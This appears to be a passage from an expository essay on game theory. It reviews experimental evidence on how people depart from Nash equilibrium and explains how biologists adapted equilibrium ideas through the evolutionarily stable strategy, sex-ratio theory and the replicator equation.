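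Zhu and colleagues compared such predictions with the share of people who chose each act. They scored each theory for "completeness". A model that always predicts an even split scores 0 per cent, and a neural network that they trained on people's choices and tested on new games scores 100 per cent. A theory whose accuracy is halfway between theirs scores 50 per cent. Nash equilibrium scored 22 per cent. A model in which people think one step ahead, dislike risk and make errors scored 82 per cent, and a version in which the errors and the depth of reasoning vary from game to game scored 97 per cent.

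The 22 per cent reflects only how well the predictions track differences between games, according to the supplement to Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint, which put the figure at 24 per cent. On the other measure of accuracy, the average squared error, Nash equilibrium did worse than predicting an even split every time (0.16 against 0.09). It loses accuracy because it predicts that everyone will choose the same act when people are in fact divided, so it can do worse than an even split even when most people choose the equilibrium act. If 70 per cent of players choose that act, a prediction of 100 per cent is off by 30 points and a prediction of 50 per cent is off by only 20.

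Participants in the experiment had about half a minute per game, at most 50 cents at stake, and no chance to learn from results. The findings are therefore relevant to Nash's rationalistic interpretation, in which players work out what to do in advance, but provide almost no evidence about his "mass action" interpretation, in which they learn from experience. The researchers also left out every game without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, where a player has to be unpredictable.

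### Thinking a few steps ahead

The idea that people think only a few steps ahead comes largely from a guessing game that the economist Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so nobody has a reason to pick a higher number. If nobody does, two-thirds of the average cannot exceed 44. Repeating this reasoning lowers the limit to 0, which is the equilibrium.

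Nagel's subjects picked 36.73 on average. The level-*k* model explains such numbers by sorting people according to how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-0 players ignore the others and, in the simplest version of the model, choose at random, so they average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0 and picks 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to be level-1 and picks 22.

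In *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran the game again with 72 students in Virginia. To see how the students reasoned, the researchers paired them and let each send their partner one suggested number, with a message arguing for it. The suggestions averaged 36.56, almost exactly Nagel's figure. Research assistants who read the messages classified eleven students as level-0 and found only three who had identified 0 as the equilibrium. Those three had no reason to play 0, because two-thirds of 36.56 is about 24, and a level-2 player's guess of 22 would have come much closer.

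A level-2 player chooses the best response to her beliefs, as rationality requires, but she wrongly believes that everyone else is level-1. Common knowledge of rationality has failed, and an experienced game theorist who expected it to fail would not pick 0 either.

The model depends heavily on what level-0 players do, and its predictions fail in a variant of another game. Players choose one of ten boxes in a row, which contain the amounts 19, 18, 17 and so on down to 11, and then 20 in the last box on the right. Each player receives the amount in the chosen box, plus 20 if that box is immediately to the left of the opponent's. If level-0 players take the largest amount, 20, a level-1 player should choose the 11 next to it, a level-2 player the 12, and only a level-9 player the 19 at the far end. Nobody thinks nine steps ahead, yet people mostly chose 19 and 20, both in the original experiment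 by Jacob Goeree and colleagues and in Wang and colleagues' replication. Of the 31 students whom the assistants classified as level-0 in this game, only 12 suggested 20, and eight suggested 19. Wang and colleagues conclude that the usual assumption about level-0 players is wrong here. Goeree and colleagues had instead proposed that players at every level make errors and expect others to make them. Both explanations may be partly right, but if the model needs a new assumption about level-0 players when the boxes are rearranged, it predicts less than it first seemed to.

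In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's choices can be explained without assuming that they think about their opponents. They built a neural network that provably cannot both form a belief about an opponent and respond to it, and trained it on 26,553 choices from 12 earlier studies. On its own, the network predicted worse than a simple model of step-by-step reasoning with two adjustable numbers. When they added a single step of responding to the network's predictions, the combined model did as well as the best existing model. Adding a second or third step made the predictions worse, possibly because the larger models fitted noise in the data.

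### Noisy best responses

The errors in Zhu and colleagues' models follow a rule called quantal response. People choose the better act more often the better it is, but not always. With two acts, the probability of choosing B is

*P*(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−η × [EU(B) − EU(A)])),

where EU is expected utility and η measures how sharply the player responds to differences in it. If η is zero she tosses a coin, and as η grows she comes closer to always choosing the best response.

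Suppose that Rowena treats points as utility and has an η of 0.1. If she is a level-1 player, she expects Colin to choose at random, so B is worth 24.5 to her and A is worth 23.5. With a difference of 1, she chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)), or about 0.52. If she is sure that Colin will play C, the difference is 17 and the probability rises to 0.85. The equilibrium act is the same in both cases, but a population of Rowenas would split almost evenly in the first case, while about 85% would choose B in the second.

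Equilibrium models can also include noise. In a quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player responds noisily to the others' actual choice probabilities, so beliefs are correct, as in a Nash equilibrium, but choices are imperfect. In the preprint, this model scored 76.5 per cent, the same as level-2 reasoning with noise, while level-1 reasoning with noise scored 77.5. When the researchers added risk aversion and let players misjudge how noisy their opponents were, level-2 reasoning and the noisy equilibrium both reached 86 per cent. Most of the improvement over Nash in these games therefore comes from allowing for people who do not always choose the best response. The data give little reason to prefer a model with a few steps of reasoning to an equilibrium with errors.

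The amount of noise depends on the game. People respond more reliably when some equilibrium gives both players their highest possible payoffs, and less reliably when the equilibrium takes more steps to find or the two acts involve awkward trade-offs. Zhu and colleagues combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 1,008 new participants and 500 new games. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less sure of their choices, although the correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

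### Players with practice

Experience does not always bring people to an equilibrium. In *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi had pairs play the same competitive game repeatedly and see the results. The game's only equilibrium was mixed. For one player in each pair, the action with the largest possible prize was the one the equilibrium uses least. These players chose it too often, 48 per cent of the time in the first block of rounds and 45 per cent in the second, and only 15 per cent of them won more points than their opponents. Those whose choices showed more anticipation of the opponent's learning came closer to the equilibrium.

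Professional athletes have practised for years and play for high stakes. Penalty kicks in football resemble matching pennies, since the kicker wants to shoot to one side while the goalkeeper dives to the other. Lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham simplify data on 1,417 professional penalties into a table of scoring rates:

| | Goalkeeper goes left | Goalkeeper goes right |
|---|---|---|
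| **Kicker shoots left** | 58% | 95% |
| **Kicker shoots right** | 93% | 70% |

If the goalkeeper goes left with probability *q*, a shot to the left scores with probability 0.95 − 0.37*q* and a shot to the right with probability 0.70 + 0.23*q*. In equilibrium these probabilities are equal, so *q* is about 0.42. The same calculation for the goalkeeper gives an equilibrium in which the kicker shoots left 38 per cent of the time. Goalkeepers actually went left 42 per cent of the time, and kickers shot left 40 per cent of the time.

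The data come from *Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003), which tested two predictions for individual players. "Minimax" is the older name for equilibrium play when one player's gain is the other's loss. Both predictions held. Success rates did not differ across the directions a player used, and a player's earlier choices did not help to predict the next one. A year earlier, Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose had studied 459 penalties in the French and Italian leagues and could not reject equilibrium either. They were more cautious in interpreting this, because most kickers take few penalties and differ in ability, which makes it hard to pool their kicks.

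Tennis offers many more choices by the same player. Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), watched recordings of ten major professional matches and noted the direction of each first serve and who won the point. They could not calculate the equilibrium mixture because they could not see which way the receiver was leaning, but they could test whether servers who used both directions won equally often with each, as equilibrium predicts. They divided every match into four cases, by server and by side of the court, which gave 40 tests on 3,026 serves. Only one test showed a significant difference at the 5 per cent level, fewer than the two expected by chance. However, the servers switched direction too often for their choices to be random, as equilibrium requires.

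Walker and Wooders then applied the same tests to a laboratory experiment by Barry O'Neill, in which 50 people played a simple card game 105 times each. Ten of the 50 had significantly different success rates with different cards, compared with the two or three expected by chance. The contrast suggests that experts come closer to equilibrium than laboratory subjects, but the tennis test was not very sensitive. Walker and Wooders' simulation showed that if receivers had leaned left half the time when equilibrium required two-thirds, the test would have failed to detect the difference in 42 per cent of cases.

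In 2023 Gauriot, Page and Wooders used a far larger dataset of nearly half a million serves and still found equal success rates among highly ranked men, though not among women or lower-ranked men. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (2024), Anderson, Rosen and colleagues counted serves at the receiver's body as a third direction and allowed a serve's success to depend on the score and on where the previous serves had gone. With these changes, they rejected equal success rates for most elite servers, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic.

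Anderson and colleagues also estimated how much these mistakes reduce servers' chances of winning. In their model, Nadal would have won 91.5 per cent of his service games against Djokovic, instead of 71 per cent, if he had always chosen the best direction. The gain is so large partly because tennis scoring magnifies small advantages. A server who wins 55 per cent of points instead of 50 wins about 62 per cent of games. But the 91.5 per cent also assumes that Djokovic keeps returning serve as before. They point out that a receiver would eventually notice the new pattern and adapt, so the figure measures a missed opportunity and is not a forecast. They attribute most of the error to servers' mistaken beliefs about which serves work, and little of it to a failure to act on those beliefs.

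*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) also reports departures from equilibrium among top male tennis players. It studies ten of the best servers from 2010 to 2015 and separates critical points, such as those when the server is close to losing the game, from the rest. Under pressure, most of these players used their better serves more often, and their success rates differed between serve directions. Most of the differences disappear when all points are pooled, so a player can mix perfectly on average and still be predictable at critical points.

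Saving a good serve for an important point may still be sensible, since opponents get used to serves they see often. Players also have limited energy, and points differ in value because those won in a lost game count for nothing. According to *Rules create unequal rewards* (2026), the best strategy for winning games without wasting effort involves winning fewer points when far behind, and top players come closer to this strategy than others do. A test that assumes a player cares only about winning the current point may count such behaviour as a mistake.

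### Chess players in the centipede game

Backward induction predicts that the first player in a centipede game will take the larger share of the money immediately, but people rarely do. In McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiments, the first player could take 40 cents and leave 10 for the other player, and each pass doubled the total. In the four-move version, only 7 per cent of games ended at the first move.

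Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij thought that chess players might play closer to equilibrium because they are used to reasoning backwards from later positions. In 2009 they reported that 69 per cent of the centipede games they ran between chess players at tournaments ended at the first move, and that every grandmaster who moved first took immediately. In the laboratory, students took at the first move in about 3 per cent of games against each other but in about 30 per cent against chess players. The students were no better at reasoning in one condition than in the other, but they faced different opponents and presumably expected them to play differently.

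Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff repeated the experiment with other tournament players and reported nearly the opposite result in 2011. About 4 per cent of their games ended at the first move, and no grandmaster ended the game there. The players also played a game called race to 100. In one version, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. A player who works backwards will see that they can win by leaving the total at 90, and before that at 80, 70 and so on. Many of the chess players worked this out, but those who did were no more likely to end the centipede game early.

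The two centipede results are still hard to reconcile, though they may differ partly because the players understood the task or one another differently. But the race to 100 makes it hard to attribute passing to an inability to reason backwards. Players in the race gain nothing by letting the opponent win, whereas a player in the centipede game has a good reason to pass if they expect the other to pass too, or are glad for both to leave with more money.

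### When money is not utility

The same ambiguity arises in the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this should offer almost nothing.

Classroom data in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) show how far most people are from equilibrium predictions. In the ultimatum game, 5,291 proposers offered an average of 44.1 out of 100 units. For the same number of responders, the smallest offer they would accept averaged 34.9. In the dictator game, where the other person has to accept whatever they get, 10,335 people gave an average of 25.7. This giving suggests that many people care about more than their own earnings. The larger offers in the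 ultimatum game suggest that proposers also consider the risk of refusal, as a strategic player would. However, the two games were played by different groups of mostly university students, so the difference may not be entirely strategic.

A responder who turns down 20 units gives up money, but she fails to maximise her utility only if money is what she wants. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people also dislike unequal outcomes. In a simple case, a responder's utility is her own money minus the amount by which the proposer's share exceeds hers. An offer of 30 is then worth 30 − 40 = −10 to her, which is worse than the 0 she gets by refusing, while an offer of 40 is worth 40 − 20 = 20. Her best response is to refuse anything below 33⅓, which is close to what the students demanded, and a proposer who knows her payoffs will offer about a third. James Andreoni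 and John Miller found in 2002 that generosity can also meet the economist's standard of consistency. When they varied what it cost people to give money away, nearly everyone's choices fitted a stable set of preferences.

Generous offers are consistent with Nash equilibrium even if both players care only about money. If the responder plans to refuse anything below 40, the proposer's best response is to offer 40, and the responder's best response is to accept it. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, because a responder who wanted only money would accept a smaller positive amount rather than get nothing. Actual refusals are harder to explain, because in this equilibrium the responder accepts the offer.

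Adjusting the payoffs can make any combination of choices an equilibrium. For example, if neither player prefers any outcome to another, every combination is an equilibrium. A theorist who can choose the payoffs after seeing the choices therefore cannot be wrong, and has not explained anything. For equilibrium to be testable, something other than the choices in question has to fix the payoffs.

One way to test a claim about people's preferences is to estimate those preferences in one situation and use them to predict behavior in another. If responders in the ultimatum game care only about how the money is divided, they should refuse the same offers no matter who or what makes them. Sally Blount tested this in 1995 by telling some responders that a random device would make the offer. They were willing to accept much less than responders who faced a person with a stake in the division. This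 counts against the simple version of inequality aversion. People may also care about intentions, but that is a new claim about their preferences and needs its own test.

Another way is to use games in which players' preferences are hard to dispute. In O'Neill's card game, each player could only win five cents or win nothing. Walker and Wooders note that the equilibrium is therefore the same whatever the players' attitudes to risk, as long as each prefers winning to losing. Many of O'Neill's subjects still did not play it. Risk aversion also cannot explain why so many people depart from the pure equilibria of Zhu and colleagues' games, though concern for others might. Pure equilibria depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, and a person who cares only about her own points ranks 34 above 17 however much she dislikes risk.

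## How can there be an equilibrium when nobody is choosing?

When the players are animals, plants or microbes, the payoff is fitness. Biologists can in principle measure fitness by counting offspring, so they do not need to infer it from the players' choices. But equilibrium becomes harder to interpret, because a Nash equilibrium is defined as one in which no player would gain by switching strategies, and an animal that inherits its strategy cannot switch.

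### What takes the place of choice

Biologists who adopted game theory replaced the parts that assume an intelligent player. In *Modeling Social and Evolutionary Games*, Potochnik describes the usual account, in which inherited traits stand in for actions, fitness for utility, and natural selection for deliberation. Potochnik thinks this account exaggerates the gap between human behaviour and evolved traits, but it is a useful guide to what the biological theory assumes.

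Replacing utility with fitness removes preferences from the theory. It also means that payoffs determine how common each strategy will be in the next generation, whereas in Nash's definition they only measure how well off each player is. An animal that gets 2 in the Hawk–Dove game leaves two more offspring, and if they inherit its strategy, other animals will meet that strategy more often.

If strategies are inherited rather than chosen, the theory needs no assumptions about what the players know. O'Connor, in *Games in the Philosophy of Biology*, gives the example of bacteria that signal to one another. How well each bacterium does depends on what the others do, and that is enough for a game, even though none of them guesses what the others are thinking. The theory instead requires a population that lasts for many generations and offspring that resemble their parents.

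In sexual species this resemblance is imperfect. Sometimes the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene. Some of their offspring inherit two copies of the same version, so the whole population cannot be of the fittest type. Van Cleve (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics*, explains that a new mutation can remove this obstacle if animals with two copies of it are as fit as those with the two different versions. Biologists who use game theory usually assume that such mutations eventually appear.

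In evolution, a rare mutant takes the place of a player who deviates. Nash's definition compares what a player gets with what the same player would have got by acting differently, whereas selection acts on differences between animals. Suppose that nearly the whole population follows one strategy and a mutant follows another. Since mutants are rare, this one will almost always meet animals that follow the common strategy, so it is in the same position as a player who switches while everyone else carries on as before. No animal has to notice that a change would be beneficial, but the right mutation has to occur. If mutants become more common, they will also start to meet one another, which Nash's definition doesn't take into account.

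Many traits can be explained without game theory. Riechert and Hammerstein advise ecologists that ordinary optimisation works best where an individual's success does not depend on what others do. The best thickness of fur for an Arctic animal, for example, depends mostly on how cold it is.

### Sons and daughters

The classic argument of this kind predates von Neumann and Morgenstern's book. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why most species produce about as many males as females, even when most of the males never mate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the example of the northern elephant seal, whose unmated males seem useless to the rest of the population.

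Every animal has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have as many offspring in total as the females do. Suppose 200 males and 800 females produce 1,000 young. The males average 5 offspring each and the females 1.25. A mother of four can expect 20 grandchildren if she has only sons, 5 if she has only daughters, and 8 if she produces the two sexes in the same proportions as the population. If a tendency to have sons is heritable, it will spread, and males will become more common.

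Once there are 500 of each sex, males and females both average 2 offspring, and a mother of four can expect 8 grandchildren whatever sex her young are. This is true even if a tenth of the males father all the young. Those males have 20 offspring each and the others have none, but sons still average 2. More precisely, selection equalises the total effort parents put into raising each sex. If a son took twice as much effort to raise as a daughter, there would be half as many sons as daughters at equilibrium.

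Equal numbers of males and females are often not best for the species. One male can father many young, so a population with fewer males and more females could usually grow faster.

### Why species are seldom the players

The first biologists who explicitly used game theory treated whole species or populations as the players. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Models as products of interdisciplinary exchange*, traces this use to a short 1958 proposal by Fisher. Fisher wanted to explain why some species, such as certain mimetic butterflies, have several distinct forms. He suggested that a species plays a mixed strategy against other species by containing each form in a certain proportion.

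The geneticist Richard Lewontin developed a similar idea in 1961, apparently without knowing of Fisher's. In his version, a population plays against nature, and its payoff is its probability of survival. The best strategy is the one whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. A plant population might last longest, for instance, if some of its members did well in wet years and others in dry ones.

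Few biologists followed Lewontin. Selection among populations can adapt them to survive only if they multiply and die out often enough to outweigh selection among their members, and in the 1960s biologists increasingly doubted that this happens. Sex ratios show how the two kinds of selection can conflict. The biologist William Hamilton (1967) pointed out that if a group produced mostly females, a male who arrived from elsewhere would father many young, and the genes for producing sons would spread with them. Selection can even destroy a population. Hamilton calculated that a mutant Y chromosome that made its bearers father only sons could spread from one male in a thousand and wipe out the population in about 15 generations.

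Hamilton also worked out what happens when males cannot travel to find mates. In many small wasps and mites, one or a few mothers lay their eggs on the same host, such as the pupa of a fly. The offspring mate with one another before the females leave to find new hosts, so a mother's sons compete for mates only with each other and with the sons of any other mothers on that host.

Suppose that two mothers share each host and lay 100 eggs each. We can score a mother by adding the number of her daughters to the number of females that mate with her sons. If both mothers have 50 sons, each scores 100. If one has only 25 sons, there are 125 females on the host and 75 males, so her sons mate with about 42 females and she scores 75 + 42 = 117. The table gives the score of the mother in the row:

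| | Other mother has 50 sons | Other mother has 25 sons |
|---|---|---|
| **50 sons** | 100 | 133 |
| **25 sons** | 117 | 150 |

In a population where mothers have 50 sons, a mutant with 25 scores 117. The mother who shares her host does better, with 133, because her sons also benefit from the extra females. But most mothers in the population score 100, so the mutant strategy spreads. Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex Ratio*, call this a type of local altruism. If two people played this game and each wanted only to outscore the other, they would choose 50 sons, which beats 25 by 133 to 117. Natural selection favours 25 because a strategy's spread depends on how it does compared with the whole population, not on who wins each encounter.

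To find the equilibrium for any number of mothers, suppose that *n* mothers share each host. One produces a proportion *s* of sons, and the others produce a proportion *r*. Her score per egg is

(1 − *s*) + *s* × [(1 − *s*) + (*n* − 1)(1 − *r*)] / [*s* + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The first term is her daughters. The second is her sons, multiplied by the number of females per male on the host. At equilibrium, a small change in *s* must not improve her score when *s* equals *r*, so the derivative with respect to *s* must be zero:

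−1 + (1 − *r*)/*r* − 1/(*nr*) = 0.

If she replaces a daughter with a son, she loses one daughter and gains an average male's share of the matings, (1 − *r*)/*r*. But there are now more males on the host and fewer females, which costs her sons 1/(*nr*) matings between them. Solving the equation gives

*r* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n*).

With two mothers, a quarter of the young should be male, and with ten, 45 per cent. As *n* grows, the proportion approaches Fisher's one half. For a single mother the formula gives zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilise their sisters. Hamilton called the ratio "unbeatable" because the genes that produce it outcompete genes for any other ratio.

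Hamilton's derivation was approximate. Taylor and Bulmer proved that no rare mutant with a different sex ratio can invade, but found that the exact figure depends on genetics. Male wasps develop from unfertilised eggs, which lowers the equilibrium for two mothers from 1/4 to 3/14, or about 21 per cent. This explains why the ratio in Hamilton's computer simulations had settled between 20.5 and 21.5 per cent.

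Hamilton's evidence from living wasps supported the direction of the effect but not its size. In the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, H. G. Wylie had found that 20 per cent of the eggs were male under normal conditions and 59 per cent when females were crowded on hosts that others had already used. Hamilton's formula never gives more than 50 per cent males.

The case of two mothers also shows how far selection among individuals can depart from what is best for the group. If both mothers produced only the few sons they needed, each would score almost 200. If both produced equal numbers of sons and daughters, each would score 100. At equilibrium each scores 150, which Hamilton was pleased to find is halfway between the two.

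### The evolutionarily stable strategy

Biologists had also generally held that animals restrain themselves in fights because injuries would otherwise threaten the survival of the species. Males of many snake species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer does not attack an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, replied that selection between groups is likely to be effective only in special circumstances, so restraint must also benefit the individual.

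To show how it could, they defined the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. Write *E*(*S*, *T*) for the payoff to an animal that plays *S* against one that plays *T*. Then *S* is an ESS if one of these conditions holds for every other strategy *T*:

- *E*(*S*, *S*) > *E*(*T*, *S*). Mutants do worse against residents than residents do against each other.
- *E*(*S*, *S*) = *E*(*T*, *S*) and *E*(*S*, *T*) > *E*(*T*, *T*). Mutants do just as well against residents, but residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

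Maynard Smith and Price included the rule for ties because a mutant that does as well as the residents can become more common by chance. Mutants will then meet each other regularly, so it matters how well they do against each other.

The half-and-half mixture in the Hawk–Dove game depends on this rule. Against an opponent that plays Hawk half the time, every strategy earns 0.5, so every mutant ties with the residents. Suppose that a mutant plays Hawk with probability *q*. Against this mutant, Hawk earns 2 − 3*q* and Dove earns 1 − *q*, so:

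- a resident earns the average of the two, 1.5 − 2*q*;
- another mutant earns *q*(2 − 3*q*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*².

The difference is 2(*q* − ½)², which is positive unless *q* is one half. The residents therefore do better against any mutant than the mutants do against each other, so the mixture is an ESS. Against a mutant that always plays Hawk, for instance, a resident loses 0.5 on average and another such mutant loses 1.

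Both conditions require that no mutant do better against *S* than *S* does against itself. *S* is therefore a best response to *S*, and two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium. A strategy can, however, form a Nash equilibrium with itself without being an ESS. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two players get 2 each if both play A, and 1 each otherwise. Both playing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But mutants that play A lose nothing in a population of B players, and they gain whenever they meet each other, so B is not an ESS.

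In their article, Maynard Smith and Price programmed five fighting strategies and simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing, scoring 60 points for a win and −100 for a serious injury. Hawks averaged −19.5 against each other, while a strategy called Mouse, which retreats as soon as the opponent does anything dangerous, averaged 19.5 against Hawks. Mouse could therefore invade a population of Hawks. Retaliator, which fights dangerously only in reply to a dangerous attack, averaged 29 against itself, and no other strategy did better against it.

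Maynard Smith and Price called Retaliator an ESS, but it does not meet the definition they gave later in the article. Mouse also averaged 29 against Retaliator, and both averaged 29 against Mouse, since neither ever starts a dangerous fight. Retaliator therefore does not break the tie by doing better against Mouse. Mice can become more common by chance, and Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed 7 per cent of the population, a strategy that occasionally tests its opponent with an attack will replace Retaliator as the main type. Their conclusion about restrained fighting still holds, because Hawks fail in either case.

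The definition of an ESS also excludes equilibria in which the two sides play differently. In the basic Hawk–Dove game, animals have no "row" or "column" role, so a single population cannot follow the rule that one plays Hawk and the other Dove. Only the half-and-half mixture remains, whereas two reasoning players have three equilibria. In the stag hunt, hunting stag and hunting hare are both ESSs, but rock–paper–scissors has none. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, Rock scores the same as the equal mixture of all three acts against either Rock or the mixture, so selection does not remove it.

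Grüne-Yanoff found no evidence that Hamilton, Price or Maynard Smith had read Nash's papers. They took basic ideas such as the payoff table from game theory and developed their own account of stability.

### Mixed behaviour and mixed populations

Maynard Smith and Price also considered contests in which neither animal can injure the other, so the one that persists longer wins. Both spend time and energy until one gives up. Suppose the prize is worth *v* and every animal gives up after spending the same amount. A mutant that holds out slightly longer will then win every contest while spending almost nothing extra, so no fixed giving-up point is stable. The ESS is to give up at random, with probability density (1/*v*)e^(−*x*/*v*) for giving up after spending *x*. Short contests are the most likely, but an animal is occasionally prepared to spend far more than the prize is worth. Against this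 mixture, every giving-up point has an average payoff of zero, because an animal spends as much as it wins on average.

They concluded that a stable population can take two forms. Each animal may vary its behaviour from contest to contest, or the animals may differ genetically, with each always giving up at its own fixed point. The Hawk–Dove mixture can take the same two forms. So can an equal sex ratio, since Fisher's argument determines only the proportions in the whole population. In many species each mother has both sons and daughters, but Hamilton mentions fungus gnats in which half the mothers have almost only sons and half have almost only daughters.

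An animal that meets a random opponent faces the same odds whether every animal chooses between Hawk and Dove at random each time or the population contains pure Hawks and pure Doves in the same proportions. In the second case, no individual plays the ESS, and neither Hawk nor Dove is an ESS by itself, but the make-up of the population is stable. An animal that could recognise individuals could also retreat from known Hawks and attack known Doves, which it could not do if every opponent chose at random each time.

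Reasoning players have no positive reason to choose the equilibrium mixture, but a population of Hawks and Doves can maintain it without any animal choosing it. If the share of Hawks rises above its equilibrium level, Hawks leave fewer offspring than Doves, and their share falls again.

### Whose payoffs can be compared?

Multiplying one player's utilities by ten leaves a game unchanged, but multiplying one strategy's fitness payoffs by ten can change which strategy the model predicts will spread. In a population with 60 per cent Hawks, Hawks average 0.2 and Doves 0.4, so Doves increase. If we multiplied only the Hawks' payoffs by ten, Hawks would average 2, and the model would predict that they increase instead. The model therefore makes sense only if all the payoffs are on one scale. Fitness provides that scale, because one surviving offspring counts the same for a Hawk as for a Dove.

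This requirement causes trouble when social scientists apply biological models to people. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the political scientist Robert Axelrod was apparently the first to do so in a social-science journal, in 1980. He ran a computer tournament between strategies and treated each strategy's average payoff as proportional to its number of offspring. Economists later adopted such models partly because the models seemed to explain equilibrium without requiring players to be so rational.

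In another 2011 paper, Grüne-Yanoff argued that these social scientists face a dilemma. A pricing policy or a custom does not usually spread because the people who follow it have more children. Many models therefore replace reproduction with imitation, in which people compare their results with those of others and copy whoever is doing better. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a simple proof that imitation in a very large population can follow the same equation that biologists use for selection. But imitators have to compare their own payoffs with other people's, and if the payoffs are utilities, such comparisons have no meaning in standard theory. A gardener may know that a lawyer earns three times as much, but this does not show that the lawyer has the higher utility.

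A modeller can avoid the problem of comparing payoffs between people by assuming that people compare only their own results and repeat whatever has worked well. Grüne-Yanoff objects that this is no longer natural selection, because the members of the population do not compete with each other. Social scientists must therefore either explain how payoffs can be compared between people or stop presenting their models as accounts of natural selection.

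The drawbacks of each option depend on the case. Firms can compare profits, so a model in which they copy their most profitable rivals does not need to compare utilities. Such a model predicts which policies will spread, but not whether the firms' owners most want those policies. An economist who only wants to know whether experience leads people to an equilibrium can do without natural selection, as Nash did in his "mass action" interpretation.

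The philosopher Schulz argues that people who share a biology may still value things differently, because cultural learning has played a crucial role in the evolution of human minds. Schulz is therefore not convinced by the argument, as it stands, that members of one species may have inherited similar preferences and that biology could thus provide a common scale of utility.

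## When do selection and learning lead to an equilibrium?

An ESS can resist rare mutants, but a population that starts elsewhere may never reach it. To find out whether it will, we need a rule for how each strategy's share of the population changes over time. Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published the standard rule in 1978.

### The replicator equation

Suppose that the followers of a strategy multiply at a rate *f*, the strategy's average payoff against the current population. The population as a whole then multiplies at a rate *m*, the average payoff of all its members. The strategy's share of the population, *x*, is its number of followers divided by the size of the population, so the share grows in proportion to the difference between the two rates:

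d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *m*).

This is the replicator equation. In the Hawk–Dove game with a share *p* of Hawks, Hawks earn 2 − 3*p* and Doves earn 1 − *p*. Hawks therefore earn (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) more than the average, and their share changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*). The share grows when it is below half and shrinks when it is above half, so any population that contains both types moves towards an even split.

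Fontanari's proof shows that imitation can follow the same equation. In a rule that the economist Karl Schlag studied in 1998, each person occasionally compares payoffs with someone chosen at random and, if the other person earned more, copies that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. If two strategies have shares *x* and *y* and payoffs *f* and *g*, their followers meet in proportion to *xy*, so the net flow from the second to the first is proportional to *xy*(*f* − *g*). Adding up the flows from all the other strategies gives *x*(*f* − *m*), where *m* is the average payoff.

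The replicator equation can also describe one person learning alone. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, recall a derivation in which a learner keeps a running total of what each act would have earned. She chooses each act with a probability proportional to e raised to its total. Her probabilities obey the replicator equation, with *m* as the average payoff of her mixture. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an introductory essay, offers a Bayesian interpretation. From one generation to the next, a strategy's share is multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, with the likelihood of the evidence in place of fitness.

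People do not always learn in these ways. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62 per cent of strategic choices. It also cites evidence that people often copy others' actions regardless of what those actions earned, perhaps because actions are easier to see than earnings. The replicator equation does not describe people who copy whatever is common.

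### Which resting places are equilibria?

A population is at a rest point if the shares of its strategies have stopped changing. If a strategy forms a Nash equilibrium with itself, a population with the corresponding shares is at rest, because all the strategies in use earn the same payoff. But some rest points are not equilibria. For example, a population made up entirely of Doves does not change, but only because Hawks cannot appear under the equation if there are none to begin with.

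Three results, which mathematicians call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, connect the equation to Nash equilibrium:

- If a rest point is stable, meaning that populations which start close enough to it stay close, it is a Nash equilibrium.
- If a population starts with every strategy present and settles down to some state, that state is a Nash equilibrium.
- If an equilibrium is strict, meaning that every other strategy does worse against it, populations that start nearby move to it.

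The first two results have the same explanation. If a rest point is not an equilibrium, some missing strategy would earn more than the average there. Once a few individuals follow that strategy, their share grows exponentially and the population moves away. An ESS also attracts nearby populations, even if it is not strict. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) surveys the replicator equation and several similar rules. None of the three results guarantees that a population will settle down.

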